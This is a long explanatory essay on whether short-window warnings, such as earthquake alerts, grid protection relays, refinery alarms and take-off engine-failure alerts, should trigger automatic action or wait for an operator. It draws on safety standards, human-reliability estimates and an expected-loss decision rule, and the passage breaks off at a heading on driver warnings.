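# When Short-Window AI Alerts Should Trigger Automatic Action Instead of Human Judgment

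## What a short-window alert is, and who or what can act on it

A short-window alert is a warning that leaves only milliseconds, seconds or minutes before the harm it predicts. Power grids, railways and factories all depend on such alerts. An alert can operate equipment directly, without anyone's prior approval, which is called automatic action. Or it can go to an operator, the person in a control room who monitors and commands the equipment, and nothing happens until that person decides, which is called deferral. Engineers settled this choice decades ago for some hazards, such as faulty power lines, which devices on the grid disconnect without human approval. Machine-learning models now produce warnings too, and for most of those the choice is still open.

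At about 12:40 p.m. on 16 October 2026, the Japan Meteorological Agency warned a wide area of northern and central Japan of possible violent shaking, after its automatic system wrongly put an earthquake's magnitude at 9.9. The alert triggered the safety system of the Tokaido Shinkansen, the high-speed line running west from Tokyo, and stopped trains in both directions between Shin-Yokohama and Toyohashi until about 1 p.m., according to FNN's *「びっくりした」緊急地震速報取り消しで各地混乱 東海道新幹線が一時運転見合わせ 木原官房長官は予算委出席を一時取り止め* (2026). Xinhua's *Japan weather agency apologizes for mistakenly issuing "9.9-magnitude" earthquake warning* (2026) reported that a magnitude 6.9 earthquake had struck Kamchatka, in Russia, and that the strongest shaking anywhere in Japan was 1 on a scale that goes up to 7. The agency withdrew the warning after eight minutes.

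If the same alert had gone to a dispatcher instead, a decision to keep the trains running and wait for confirmation would have turned out to be right. But in a real magnitude 9 earthquake, waiting could have been disastrous. Strong shaking travels through rock at 3 to 4 kilometres a second, or more than 1,400 kilometres in eight minutes, so it would have reached much of the warned area while the trains were still at full speed.

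The needless stop caused a delay of about twenty minutes. A justified stop causes roughly the same delay. Shimotsuke Shimbun's *山梨県で震度６弱 東北新幹線が緊急停止、15分後再開* reports that after a real earthquake in Yamanashi, west of Tokyo, in June 2026, three other Shinkansen lines cut their power automatically and were running again about 15 minutes later. Such short delays make automatic action fairly easy to defend here, but it is harder to defend when the action can do serious damage.

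Some organisations use both automatic action and human judgment for a single alert. BART, the rail system of the San Francisco Bay Area, automates the slowing of trains, which has to happen within seconds, and leaves people to decide whether the track is safe, which can wait. A server calculates how strong the shaking will be. If the shaking will exceed level IV (light) on the Modified Mercalli scale, which grades shaking at a given place, the server signals trains to slow down from speeds of up to 70 miles per hour. If the earthquake was large, train operators then either hold the train until they have authorisation or drive at about 27 miles per hour to the next station. Staff inspect the track, and the control centre decides when normal service resumes.

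### Windows and errors

The window is the time between the alert and the harm. Suppose an earthquake's strong shaking travels at 3.5 kilometres a second, and the warning system issues an alert 8 seconds after the earthquake starts. Shaking reaches a railway 100 kilometres away after about 29 seconds, which leaves a window of about 21 seconds. At 20 kilometres, it arrives after about 6 seconds, before the alert. California Earthquake Early Warning's *Get Alerts* gives "seconds to tens of seconds" as the usual warning, and cautions that some people will get their alert only once they feel the ground move.

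The action also takes up part of the window. A train that brakes at 1 metre per second squared takes 19 seconds to slow from 70 to 27 miles per hour. On the railway 100 kilometres away, that leaves little more than a second for anyone to decide whether to brake.

Alerts go wrong in two ways. A false alarm is an alert that isn't followed by the harm it predicted, even if some event did occur. A missed event is harm that arrives with no alert, or with one too late to use. In December 2025 the US ShakeAlert system issued a false alert for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near the California-Nevada border, and people hundreds of miles away received it, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin (2025) to the US Geological Survey. Japan's October alert was a false alarm for a train on the stopped stretch of line in Shizuoka, because the earthquake was real but the alert got its size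 and location badly wrong.

The equipment that acts on alerts is part of operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment. On the power grid, the central device is the protection relay. It measures quantities such as current and voltage, and disconnects ("trips") equipment when those measurements meet preset conditions.

### Four steps that a machine can take over

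"Automated" is too coarse a word for most of these systems. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Designers can set each one anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, and one system can combine different settings. The paper's primary criterion for choosing the settings is their effect on human performance. Its secondary criteria, reliability and the consequences of the resulting decisions, also matter a lot for short-window alerts.

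The Shinkansen automates all four steps. JR East's *地震発生時に新幹線をさらに早く緊急停止させます* (2023) describes how seismometers measure the shaking, software judges whether it is dangerous, a signal goes to the electrical substations, and the loss of power brings the trains to an emergency stop. An earthquake alert on a mobile phone automates only the first two steps, and the person holding the phone decides whether to get under a table.

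Aircraft collision warnings fall in between, because the warning and the choice of response are automated but the action is not. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, uses the example of TCAS, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. TCAS detects the other aircraft, predicts the conflict and picks the manoeuvre, but cannot fly it. The pilots are supposed to begin the manoeuvre within 5 seconds, though they may disregard the advice if they are certain it is wrong.

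Leaving the last step to people is risky even when they decide well and quickly, because they can make mistakes in carrying out the decision. Inagaki gives the example of a Boeing 757 that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The pilots began the escape manoeuvre immediately when the ground-proximity alarm sounded, but they did not retract the speed brake, which they had extended earlier. Inagaki argues that a mechanism to retract it automatically could have prevented the crash.

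Automating the first step can also shape what a person gets to judge. If an engine catches fire during take-off, the fire bell may stay silent until the aircraft has climbed to, say, 400 feet. Designers chose that delay so that the crew would not have to deal with the alarm at the worst moment, and in effect they made part of the crew's decision years in advance.

The four steps also help to locate errors. Both defects behind Japan's false alert in October 2026 were in the analysis step, according to News On Japan's *Japan Meteorological Agency Fixes System After False M9.9 Earthquake Alert*. A programming defect let the system use different epicentres to calculate magnitude and shaking. A separate mistake, made during a system update, caused the magnitude calculation to include distant earthquake sources that it should have excluded.

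In an earlier false forecast, on 1 August 2016, the error occurred one step sooner, when a power-supply fault at a single station in Chiba, near Tokyo, made the seismometer's output jump, according to the Japan Meteorological Agency's *緊急地震速報（予報）の誤情報の発表への対処策について* (2016). The system predicted the highest level of shaking over a wide area, although there was no earthquake.

A person might have caught either error. The largest earthquake ever recorded by instruments was a 9.5, in Chile in 1960, as AsiaOne's *When Japan's earthquake warning system cries wolf* (2026) pointed out, so a seismologist might well have doubted a 9.9. But software can make that kind of plausibility check much faster. After the 2016 error, the agency announced that it would program its system to reject physically impossible readings and cap the magnitude at a seismologically credible value, yet ten years later it still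 put out a 9.9. A software check is worth having, but it can fail along with the rest of the program.

### Fixed rules and learned estimates

A protection relay applies a fixed rule to a measurement. The simplest kind, an overcurrent relay, compares the current in a line with a set value and trips the line if the current stays above that value for a set time. If the setting is bad, the relay will consistently do the wrong thing, but an engineer can still work out beforehand what it will do for any given input.

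A learned model estimates a probability from past data. Its developers might fit it to thousands of electrical waveforms, some from equipment that failed soon afterwards and some from equipment that did not. Given a new waveform, the model might estimate a 0.8 probability that the equipment will soon fail. Someone still has to choose the probability at which the equipment should act. The estimate also becomes less reliable the more the present grid differs from the one in the data. Idaho National Laboratory's *SI-Assisted Fault Detection* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", here meaning AI) notes that a model trained on an area with no power generation may need retraining if generators are later connected there.

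Learned models are attractive largely because they can detect weak signs of a fault early. A relay usually responds to a fault that has already begun, while a model may flag equipment that is still working. An earlier warning leaves more time to act, but the prediction is also more likely to be wrong.

Railway engineers face a similar trade-off, even in systems that may not use machine learning. An earthquake sends out fast, weak P-waves and slower, more destructive S-waves. JR East's system can stop trains based on the measured amplitude of the S-waves, much as a relay would, or based on the earthquake's distance, direction and magnitude, which it estimates from the P-waves. The P-wave method is quicker, but it relies on an inference about shaking that has not arrived.

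Utilities have been cautious about letting learned models act. Idaho National Laboratory expects the models to serve mainly as passive tools for the first few years of adoption, while existing protection continues to handle severe faults independently of them. It acknowledges that human review limits the models' speed advantage and that autonomous tripping would require much more evidence and testing.

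*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) also advises caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote this voluntary guidance with eight other agencies. The worry is reasonable, but it doesn't settle whether a short-window alert should trigger automatic action, because the harm the alert warns of may also arrive before an operator notices.

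### Dependability and relay security

Protection engineers use the terms dependability and relay security for avoiding the two kinds of error. Dependability is the likelihood that a system trips when it should. Relay security, which is unrelated to cybersecurity, is the likelihood that it does not trip when it should not. Lowering the current at which a relay trips increases dependability but reduces security, because the relay catches more real faults but also disconnects more healthy lines. Lowering the probability threshold on a learned model has the same effect.

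Adding relays can reduce the conflict but does not remove it. Suppose that each relay misses 1% of real faults and trips wrongly on 1% of harmless disturbances, and that relays err independently. (The 1% rates are made up to keep the arithmetic easy.)

| Arrangement | Real faults missed | Wrong trips on harmless disturbances |
|---|---|---|
| One relay | 1% | 1% |
| Two relays, either can trip the line | 0.01% | 1.99% |
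| Two relays, both must agree | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Three relays, any two must agree | about 0.03% | about 0.03% |

The apparent gain in the last row depends heavily on the assumption that the devices make errors independently. This is often untrue of real equipment. For example, three relays with the same wrong setting will all make the same mistake. Requiring agreement can also add delay if one device has to wait for another.

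Earthquake warning has the same problem with waiting. A forecast based on one seismic station comes out sooner than one confirmed by a second station, but it is more likely to be wrong. The 2016 false forecast came from a single station. The Japan Meteorological Agency's *緊急地震速報（予報）の適切な取り扱いの徹底について* (2016), a notice to the companies that distribute its forecasts, repeated existing guidance that distributors should not use single-station forecasts to warn people, but that users who need speed may use them to control equipment if they accept the risk.

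The agency's rule sends the least certain information to machines rather than to people for judgement. This makes sense if the machine can use the extra seconds and a wrong stop does little harm. A factory that stops a machine unnecessarily can restart it. The same forecast caused widespread confusion when it spread among the public in 2016.

### How long the windows are

Windows differ greatly by hazard. The earthquake figure in the table below comes from California Earthquake Early Warning. The others are rough orders of magnitude that vary with the equipment and the event.

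| Hazard | What gives the warning | Approximate window |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical fault, such as a short circuit on a line | Abnormal current or voltage at a relay | Tens of milliseconds |
| Cascading trips, where one disconnection overloads other equipment | The first trips, and swings in power flow, voltage or frequency | Seconds to minutes |
| Earthquake shaking | The first, weaker seismic waves | Seconds to tens of seconds |
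| Slow overload, where a line carries too much current, heats up and sags | Current above the line's rating | Minutes to tens of minutes |
| Solar storm, which can drive damaging currents through transformers | Spacecraft between the Sun and the Earth that measure the incoming solar wind | Tens of minutes |

Alerts at the top of the table can't really be left to a person, because the fault will have done its damage before anyone has read the alarm. For those at the bottom, there is often time for a phone call. The hard cases are in between, where a person might just manage to respond and an automatic system would certainly be faster but might be acting on a mistake. Which alerts justify acting before a person has judged them?

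## How much time a person needs to act on an alarm

Refineries, chemical plants and fuel depots rely on people to respond to some alarms and automatic shutdowns to respond to others, and their engineers have written rules for choosing between the two. Those rules start with the process safety time, which is the time between a failure and the hazardous event it leads to if the safety system does not act. *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time* (Akintoye and Harrow, 2016) takes this definition from IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in process plants. An operator has only part of the process safety time to respond to an alarm.

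### Where the minutes go

When something goes wrong, time passes before the alarm sounds. The level, pressure or temperature has to reach the alarm setting, and the sensor and alarm system need a moment to react. The operator then has to notice the alarm, work out what is happening, decide what to do and do it. After that, the equipment needs time to respond, because a valve takes time to close and a hot vessel takes time to cool.

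The time a person needs to notice an alarm, diagnose the problem and act varies a lot. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* examines these steps. The Process Safety Leadership Group, made up of British regulators and companies, produced it after the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot. Noticing an alarm is quick, provided someone is present and other alarms do not hide it. Diagnosis can take much longer if the operator has never met the situation, which is quite likely on a well-run site. Acting may mean closing a valve by remote control, or radioing a colleague to walk to a valve and turn it by hand.

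The allowable response time is the longest an operator can take after the alarm sounds and still prevent the harm:

allowable response time = process safety time − time until the alarm sounds − time for the equipment to respond

In one example, a fuel tank 20 metres tall holds 10,000 cubic metres, or 500 per metre of height. Fuel flows in at 1,200 cubic metres an hour, which is 20 a minute, so the level rises 4 centimetres a minute. (The tank and its filling rate come from one of the Process Safety Leadership Group's examples; the other numbers are illustrative.) Filling should stop at 19.4 metres, but the control system fails to stop it. The tank will overflow when the level rises another 60 centimetres, so the process safety time is 15 minutes.

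| Step | Minutes | Time since the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Level rises 8 cm to the alarm setting | 2 | 2 |
| Sensor and alarm system react | 1 | 3 |
| Operator notices the alarm | 1 | 4 |
| Operator diagnoses the problem | 3 | 7 |
| Operator decides what to do | 2 | 9 |
| Operator commands a valve to close | 1 | 10 |
| Valve closes and the flow stops | 2 | 12 |
| Margin before the tank overflows | 3 | 15 |

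The alarm sounds 3 minutes after the failure and the valve needs 2 minutes to close, so the allowable response time is 15 − 3 − 2 = 10 minutes. The operator uses 7 of them.

Now suppose the valve has no remote control, so carrying out the decision takes 6 minutes instead of 1. The operator needs 12 minutes in total but has only 10. The flow stops 2 minutes after the tank is full, and up to 40 cubic metres of fuel spill. The alarm and the operator's judgment are as good as before, but the human response is now too slow to be a usable safeguard.

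Faster filling has a similar effect. At double the flow, the process safety time halves to 7.5 minutes and the level reaches the alarm setting in 1 minute. But the alarm system still takes 1 minute to react and the valve 2 minutes to close, so the allowable response time falls by nearly two-thirds, from 10 minutes to 3.5.

Lowering the alarm setting by 4 centimetres gives the operator another minute, but ordinary surges in the tank will set off the alarm if the setting is too close to the normal level. A learned model that predicted the failure might give the operator more time than that, but the operator might then spend longer on diagnosis because the tank would still look normal.

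The 7 minutes in the table is also one operator's time, and the tank would overflow if a new operator needed 11 minutes. The Process Safety Leadership Group warns that people who assess these responses often find the right action obvious and assume it needs very little time. It wants them to consider the worst case, including new operators and experienced ones who have not seen that alarm before.

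Published process safety times are not always comparable, because engineers measure them from different starting points. Akintoye and Harrow quote the IEC definition, but their own formula starts at the alarm setting, dividing the distance between that setting and the limit by the rate of change. For this tank, it gives 52 ÷ 4 = 13 minutes instead of 15.

### How much credit an alarm can earn

Safety engineers rate a safeguard by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails when needed. For an alarm that relies on a human response, the usual limit is 0.1, or one failure in ten. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), treats 0.1 as typical for an operator in a well-designed system. It considers 0.01 the best an operator can achieve, and only with exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training.

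*Saved by the Bell* (2009), a paper from the safety consultancy exida, works through the example of a plant that loses its cooling water once every two years. It multiplies that frequency by the chance that each safeguard fails and the chance that the escaping material ignites. Assuming the operator fails 20% of the time, the result is one fire in about 48,000 years. If the calculation didn't count on the operator at all, the result would be one in about 9,500 years, and the company might have to buy a more reliable automatic system to make up the difference.

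If the claimed probability of failure is below 0.1, HSE's guide for its inspectors, *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, treats the alarm as part of a safety instrumented system, the same category as an automatic shutdown. The much stricter requirements of IEC 61511 then apply. The Process Safety Leadership Group adds that a specialist would have to estimate the chance of human error in observing, diagnosing, planning and acting.

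There is little evidence behind these probabilities. *Getting the most from your safety alarms*, by Fialkowski, Garcia and Sands, reproduces typical values from IEC 61511, which include 0.1 for an operator's response to alarms but 0.5 to 1.0 for human performance under stress. An emergency that leaves a few minutes to act is presumably stressful, so it is not obvious why 0.1 should apply.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was far more optimistic about operators in 1982, when it considered automating more of their actions. According to its *Item B-17*, the NRC assumed that trained and practised operators would fail once in 100 demands in the high-stress period just after an accident begins, and that automatic controls would fail once in 10,000. Reactor operators may well be better drilled than most, but the two estimates for people under stress still differ by a factor of at least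 50, and both are planning assumptions.

Companies' own estimates have not been much better. Chambers (2016) assessed British fuel depots' safety studies after Buncefield. In *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*, he reports that engineers took human-error figures from unrelated settings and rarely analysed the operator's actual task. The 0.1 limit is probably a convention that stops companies from claiming too much.

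### The conditions attached

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. At Buncefield, a level sensor failed, so the tank's high-level alarm never reached the operator. A separate switch that should have stopped the flow also failed. Under the Process Safety Leadership Group's rules, an alarm that takes its reading from a gauge does not count as protection against the failure of that gauge. An operator's response also does not count if it depends on the valve or pump that initially failed.

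Independence is harder to show for people than for equipment. Chambers points out that at a fuel depot the same operator typically chooses the tank, watches it fill, stops the flow and answers the alarm. An operator who is mistaken about which tank is filling may misunderstand the alarm too. HSE therefore rejects claims in which the operator depends on the ordinary control system's sensor, works a valve that belongs to another safeguard, or has other demands at the time.

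Testing matters because an alarm can stop working without anyone noticing. Chambers gives the usual approximation for the average probability that equipment fails on demand, which is the yearly rate of undetected dangerous failures multiplied by the test interval in years and divided by two. For an alarm that fails this way once in 20 years and is tested every year, the probability is 0.05 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.025. If the operator also fails one time in ten, the alarm and operator together fail about 12% of the time. Testing the alarm every six months lowers that only to about 11%, because most of the failures are human. Drills are the closest equivalent to a test for the operator, but Chambers says it is difficult to establish whether people keep performing as well as the original estimate assumed.

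IEC 62682, *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), includes allowable response time in its alarm timeline and divides the operator's part into detecting, diagnosing and responding. The IEC adapted the first edition from ISA-18.2, the International Society of Automation's alarm management standard, and the 2022 edition incorporates changes from ISA's 2016 revision. In both standards, alarms that matter for safety can go into a "highly managed" class with extra requirements, which in IEC 62682 cover areas such as testing and training records.

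The remaining conditions concern the control room. The Process Safety Leadership Group wants someone always present to respond, a written response that operators have practised, and a high-priority alarm that stands out from the others. It also advises caution about giving the alarm any credit for reducing risk if the operator might have to ask a supervisor what to do. If a plant does not meet the basic conditions, exida assigns a failure probability of 1.0, so the alarm gets no credit.

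Fialkowski and colleagues argue that it may be wrong to claim any risk reduction from an operator's response to alarms if the operator averages more than 12 alarms an hour or nobody monitors the number of alarms. Frequent false alarms also make operators less likely to respond.

### Ten, twenty and thirty minutes

Many organisations also set a minimum response time. If the window is shorter, they don't rely on a person, whatever the other details of the case. The American Petroleum Institute's overfill standard, API 2350, gives default response times for tanks where nobody has calculated one, according to Inspenet. PROCESS Worldwide's *Reducing the risk of overfills* explains that these times run until the flow has stopped, so they include the time the valve takes to close. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), guidance from the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, brings together several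 minimums set by nuclear regulators.

| Minimum | Where it applies | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | One company's alarms, as reported by exida | Company policy |
| 10 minutes | One company's fuel tanks, in the Process Safety Leadership Group's examples | Timed emergency exercises |
| 15, 30, 45 or 60 minutes, by tank category | API 2350 | Default where no calculation exists |
| More than 20 minutes | exida's condition for a failure probability of 0.1 | Rule of thumb from a safety textbook |
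| 20 to 30 minutes | EEMUA 191, an industry guide to alarms, as reported by Akintoye and Harrow | Industry recommendation |
| 30 minutes | UK nuclear safety systems | Design principle |
| 30 minutes in the control room, 60 elsewhere on site | Example values from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Conservative assumption that designers must justify |

Of these, only the fuel-tank company's 10 minutes is clearly based on measured response times. The company timed its staff in exercises and then chose one conservative figure for all its tanks.

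The tank with a 15-minute process safety time passes the first company's 10-minute rule but fails the 20-minute ones. Another of the Process Safety Leadership Group's examples is more permissive, allowing only 5 minutes between the high-level alarm and a complete stop, with an automatic trip set at a slightly higher level as a backup. The example includes no explanation of the 5-minute figure.

The 20-minute rules can exclude many alarms. Akintoye and Harrow simulated three hazards at a chemical plant: an overheating compressor, rising pressure in a distillation column and a falling liquid level at the column's base. All three left the operator far less than 20 minutes to act after the alarm, so Akintoye and Harrow concluded that an operator's response could not count as a safeguard.

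ONR's 30-minute nuclear rule is meant to make designers provide automatic systems that can cope alone at first, because ONR considers operator error most likely just after an event begins, when people are under stress and facing many alarms at once. ONR acknowledges that the 30 minutes do not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need.

Under ONR's rule, a safety case cannot ordinarily rely on operators until 30 minutes after the control room receives an indication that a safety system needs to operate. This applies even if analysts estimate that operators will be ready to act after 12 minutes. If the estimate is 40 minutes, the safety case uses 40. The operators must also finish before the last moment at which the safety system can start and still make the plant safe. European regulators count the 30 minutes from the initiating event, which may be slightly earlier than the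 indication.

Operators may still act during the 30 minutes. They can start a safety system that has not started by itself, but the design should prevent them from switching off one that is responding correctly. ONR also accepts that some tasks need less time. For example, a crane driver is already at the controls when an alarm sounds and always has the same response, which is to stop the crane.

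Fixed times have had a mixed history in the United States. The American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984) set minimum times to help designers decide which actions they could leave to an operator. A few years later, the society's working group went back to industry data to check whether the time tests held up, according to *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*. The NRC, which had said in 1978 that a time criterion was needed, closed the question in 2000 without new requirements because it judged that better training, simulators and emergency procedures had dealt with the problem. The current edition of the society's standard, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), covers how to calculate and validate the time for particular actions. This seems sounder than using one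 number for everything, though it takes more work.

A window of three minutes or less fails every rule in the table, so the disagreement among the rules doesn't matter for many short-window alerts. Someone may still respond in time, but the designer cannot count on it.

### Enough time and a poor response

A long window makes human judgment possible but does not ensure that the judgment will be good. ONR tells its inspectors that available time is never the only influence on how operators perform and may not be the main one. Clear displays, procedures and training also matter.

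According to exida, operators received 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the 1994 explosion at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales, an average of one every 2.4 seconds. An operator who needed 3 minutes to diagnose each alarm would have got through three or four in that time.

Evidence that people can act in time may also leave out the hardest cases. NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) describes a change at the Salem 2 reactor in New Jersey. After a small leak of reactor coolant, operators would have had 11.3 minutes to switch the emergency cooling to a new source of water, which required more than ten manual steps. The plant's owner had tested crews on a simulator, but the simulator could not reproduce the hardest case, in which a valve fails to close automatically. The NRC found the evidence inadequate.

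More time also gives an operator more opportunity to do harm. The IAEA's design rules, which ONR quotes, allow designers to rely on manual action when an event develops slowly. But designers must then assess how an operator could make things worse by misdiagnosing the problem or mishandling the equipment.

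## Weighing a false action against a late one

Choosing between human judgment and automatic action means weighing the risk that an operator responds too late to a real threat against the risk that an automatic system responds to a false one. Both the probability of each error and the harm it would do matter. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) proposes comparing the two options by expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The calculation uses the rates of misses and false alarms for the human and the machine, the benefits of right decisions and the harms of wrong ones, and how often failures happen. For short-window alerts, it also needs the probability that the operator responds too late.

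### The decision rule

Suppose an alert has just sounded. Six quantities matter:

- p, the posterior probability, which is the probability that the threat is real given that the alert has sounded
- L, the loss if nobody stops a real threat
- C, the cost of acting when there is no threat
- r, the chance that a person responds in time, which depends heavily on the allowable response time
- h, the chance that a person who is in time acts on a real alert
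- f, the chance that a person who is in time acts on a false alert

If the equipment acts automatically, it stops a real threat but loses C on a false alarm, so the expected loss is (1 − p)C. If everyone ignores the alert, the expected loss is pL.

Deferral can go wrong in two ways. A person stops a real threat only by being in time and deciding to act, which has probability rh, so the loss L still happens with probability 1 − rh. The person may also act on a false alert, which has probability rf. The expected loss from deferral is therefore:

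pL(1 − rh) + (1 − p)rfC

Automatic action has a lower expected loss than deferral when:

p/(1 − p) > (C/L) × (1 − rf)/(1 − rh)

The left side is the odds that the threat is real. On the right, C/L is the ratio of the two costs. In the last fraction, 1 − rf is the share of needless actions that deferral would avoid, and 1 − rh is the share of real threats that deferral would let through.

In an illustrative case, a missed threat does ten times as much harm as a needless action (L = 10C), and a person who reviews an alert in time acts on 95% of real alerts and 10% of false ones. If the person is in time for half of the alerts, the last fraction is 0.95 ÷ 0.525, or about 1.81. Multiplying by C/L gives odds of 0.181, or a probability of about 15%.

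| Chance that the person is in time (r) | Ignore the alert if p is | Defer if p is | Act automatically if p is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 9% | never | above 9% |
| 0.5 | below 1% | 1% to 15% | above 15% |
| 0.9 | below 1% | 1% to 39% | above 39% |
| 1 | below 1% | 1% to 64% | above 64% |

A shorter window lowers the confidence in an alert needed to justify automatic action, because an operator is less likely to respond in time. When the window is long enough that the operator always responds in time, automation adds little except needless actions, since the operator would catch nearly all the real threats anyway. If the window is too short for the operator ever to respond in time, deferring to them is the same as ignoring the alert, so automatic action only has to be better than doing nothing.

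The threshold rises fastest when the operator is almost certain to act in time. It is 39% at r = 0.9 and 64% at r = 1, so a small doubt about whether someone will be at the desk lowers it considerably.

The case for deferral also depends on the operator's ability to tell real alerts from false ones. If an operator acts on false alerts as often as on real ones, h equals f, the last fraction becomes 1, and the threshold drops back to 9% however long the window is.

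The 9% in the first row is the threshold C/(C + L). Wu, Beck and Heaton (2012), in *Decision criteria for Earthquake Early Warning applications*, show that an earlier proposal for earthquake alerts reduces to this threshold. They leave out the human operator because intervention would probably use up too much of the warning time.

Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes a similar calculation for LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted help. Depending on that estimate and the likely benefits and drawbacks, it did nothing, asked the user, or went ahead. Asking does little harm when an email can wait, but with a short-window alert it takes up time that the action may need.

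### Rare threats

The posterior probability depends on the base rate, which is how often the threat occurs. Suppose a detector checks equipment once a minute, and a threat is present in 1 of every 10,000 checks, or about once a week. The detector raises an alert in 99% of checks where there is a threat and in 1% of checks where there isn't.

That sounds like a good detector, but it produces about 14 false alerts a day. In a million checks there are 100 threats, of which it detects 99, and 999,900 harmless checks, of which 9,999 set off a false alert. So p is 99 ÷ 10,098, or about 1%. Using the same costs and the same operator as before, the 10,098 alerts lead to these losses:

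| Response | Detected threats not stopped | Needless actions | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic action | 0 | 9,999 | 9,999C |
| Deferral to a person who is always in time | about 5 | about 1,000 | about 1,050C |
| Ignoring every alert | 99 | 0 | 990C |

Automatic action is about ten times as costly as ignoring the alerts. Deferral roughly breaks even, and that is before counting the operator's time.

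Improving the detection rate hardly helps, because p would still be about 1% even if the detector caught all 100 threats. Cutting false alarms from 1% of harmless checks to 0.1% raises p to 9%, which is about where automatic action starts to make sense if nobody could respond in time. If an operator could always respond in time, p would have to reach 64%, which allows only one false alarm in about 18,000 harmless checks.

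A low p can still justify automatic action if a needless action does little enough harm. With the original detector, automatic action is better than ignoring the alert whenever a missed threat is more than 101 times as bad as a needless action. A derailment at full speed is surely more than 101 times as bad as a twenty-minute delay, so automatically stopping Shinkansen trains would be better than ignoring the alerts even if 99% of them were false.

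In *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy*, Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019) simulated 10 million earthquakes across California and an ideal warning system that instantly received each one's final magnitude and location. The shaking at any one place still varied around the prediction by about a factor of two. The table shows the results for a user who suffers damage when the ground accelerates at more than 20% of gravity. The last two columns show how much of the preventable loss the user avoids if the damage costs 100 times or 5 times as much as the protective action.

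| Act if the probability of damaging shaking is at least | False alerts, as a share of all alerts | Damaging earthquakes caught | Loss avoided at 100 to 1 | Loss avoided at 5 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 79% | about 84% | 80% | about 4% |
| 10% | 70% | 73% | about 71% | about 24% |
| 50% | 31% | 28% | 28% | about 20% |
| 90% | 6% | 2% | about 2% | about 2% |

(The figures marked "about" are calculations from the paper's formula and its other results.)

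A system that acts only when damage is more likely than not misses 72% of damaging earthquakes. Small earthquakes are so common that the few with unexpectedly strong shaking outnumber the large ones. Only 0.051% of the simulated earthquakes were strong or close enough for the system to predict shaking above the damage level.

A system whose alerts are mostly false can be the best one available for someone who only has to get under a desk, but the same setting is nearly worthless for the 5-to-1 user. The share of false alerts is therefore little help in deciding whether a system should act automatically unless the harm from a false action and from a late one is also known.

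### Stopping an aircraft on the runway

Inagaki applied expected losses to the decision of whether to stop an aircraft when an engine-failure alert sounds during take-off. The window here is much shorter, with only 1 or 2 seconds for the pilot to recognise the alert, analyse the situation, decide, and pull back the throttles. The standard rule depends on a speed called V1, which varies with the aircraft's weight, the runway and other conditions. The pilot should stop if the aircraft is below V1, and otherwise take off and then make an emergency landing.

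Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety*, models a pilot's response to an engine-failure alert during takeoff. The alert can be false, and the pilot can judge it correctly, judge it wrongly or hesitate. When hesitating, a trustful pilot assumes the engine has failed, and a distrustful one assumes it is working. The model includes three kinds of loss: an unnecessary stop; a wrong decision to take off, which forces the crew to dump fuel and make an emergency landing; and an overrun, in which the aircraft brakes too late and runs off the end of the runway.

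Inagaki then compared the expected losses for an automated system and for both kinds of pilot.

| When the alert sounds | Who can start stopping before V1 | Who has the lowest expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Far below V1 | Pilot or automation | Pilot |
| Near V1 | Automation, or a pilot who does not hesitate | Depends on the situation |
| Almost at V1 | Automation only | Depends on the situation |
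| Almost at V1, but slightly later | Neither | Automation |

Far below V1, a slightly slow response from the pilot is acceptable, and the pilot may recognise a false alert that an automated system would act on. In the decision rule, r is high in this case.

The third row is more surprising because the model does not always favour automation, even though the automation could stop in time and no pilot could. The alert might be false, in which case stopping would be a mistake. Similarly, the decision rule still requires p to be above 9% for automatic action when r = 0.

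In the last row, the right decision is to take off even if the engine really has failed, because it is too late to stop. The automation has the lowest expected loss there because it would continue the takeoff, while a hesitant pilot might try to stop and overrun the runway.

A better display might achieve the same thing. The words "Engine failure" mean "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, so the pilot has to interpret them under pressure. Inagaki proved that if the display said "Go" or "Abort", the expected losses in the last row would be equal, and the pilot could still make the decision.

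In a flight-simulator experiment by Inagaki, Takae and Moray, the display's new messages helped people decide correctly, but some still overran the runway when they had full control. Nobody overran it when the computer could take over and continue the take-off. The proof covers the choice between stopping and going, but not whether people carry it out in time.

The model has other limits. It ranks the options only at the two extremes. In the middle rows, the better option depends on how reliable the sensor is and how harmful each mistake would be. Engine failure is also just one reason to reject a take-off. Inagaki notes that a fire, a burst tyre or a bird strike can produce similar symptoms, and a system that responded only to the engine sensor could misread them.

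V1 is a simplification because it uses a single speed to judge whether the aircraft can still stop. *Safety Monitoring and Prognostics for Automatic Aircraft Take-off* describes a more direct approach, in which a computer continually predicts the braking distance from the aircraft's current state and noisy sensor data.

### Warning a driver or braking the car

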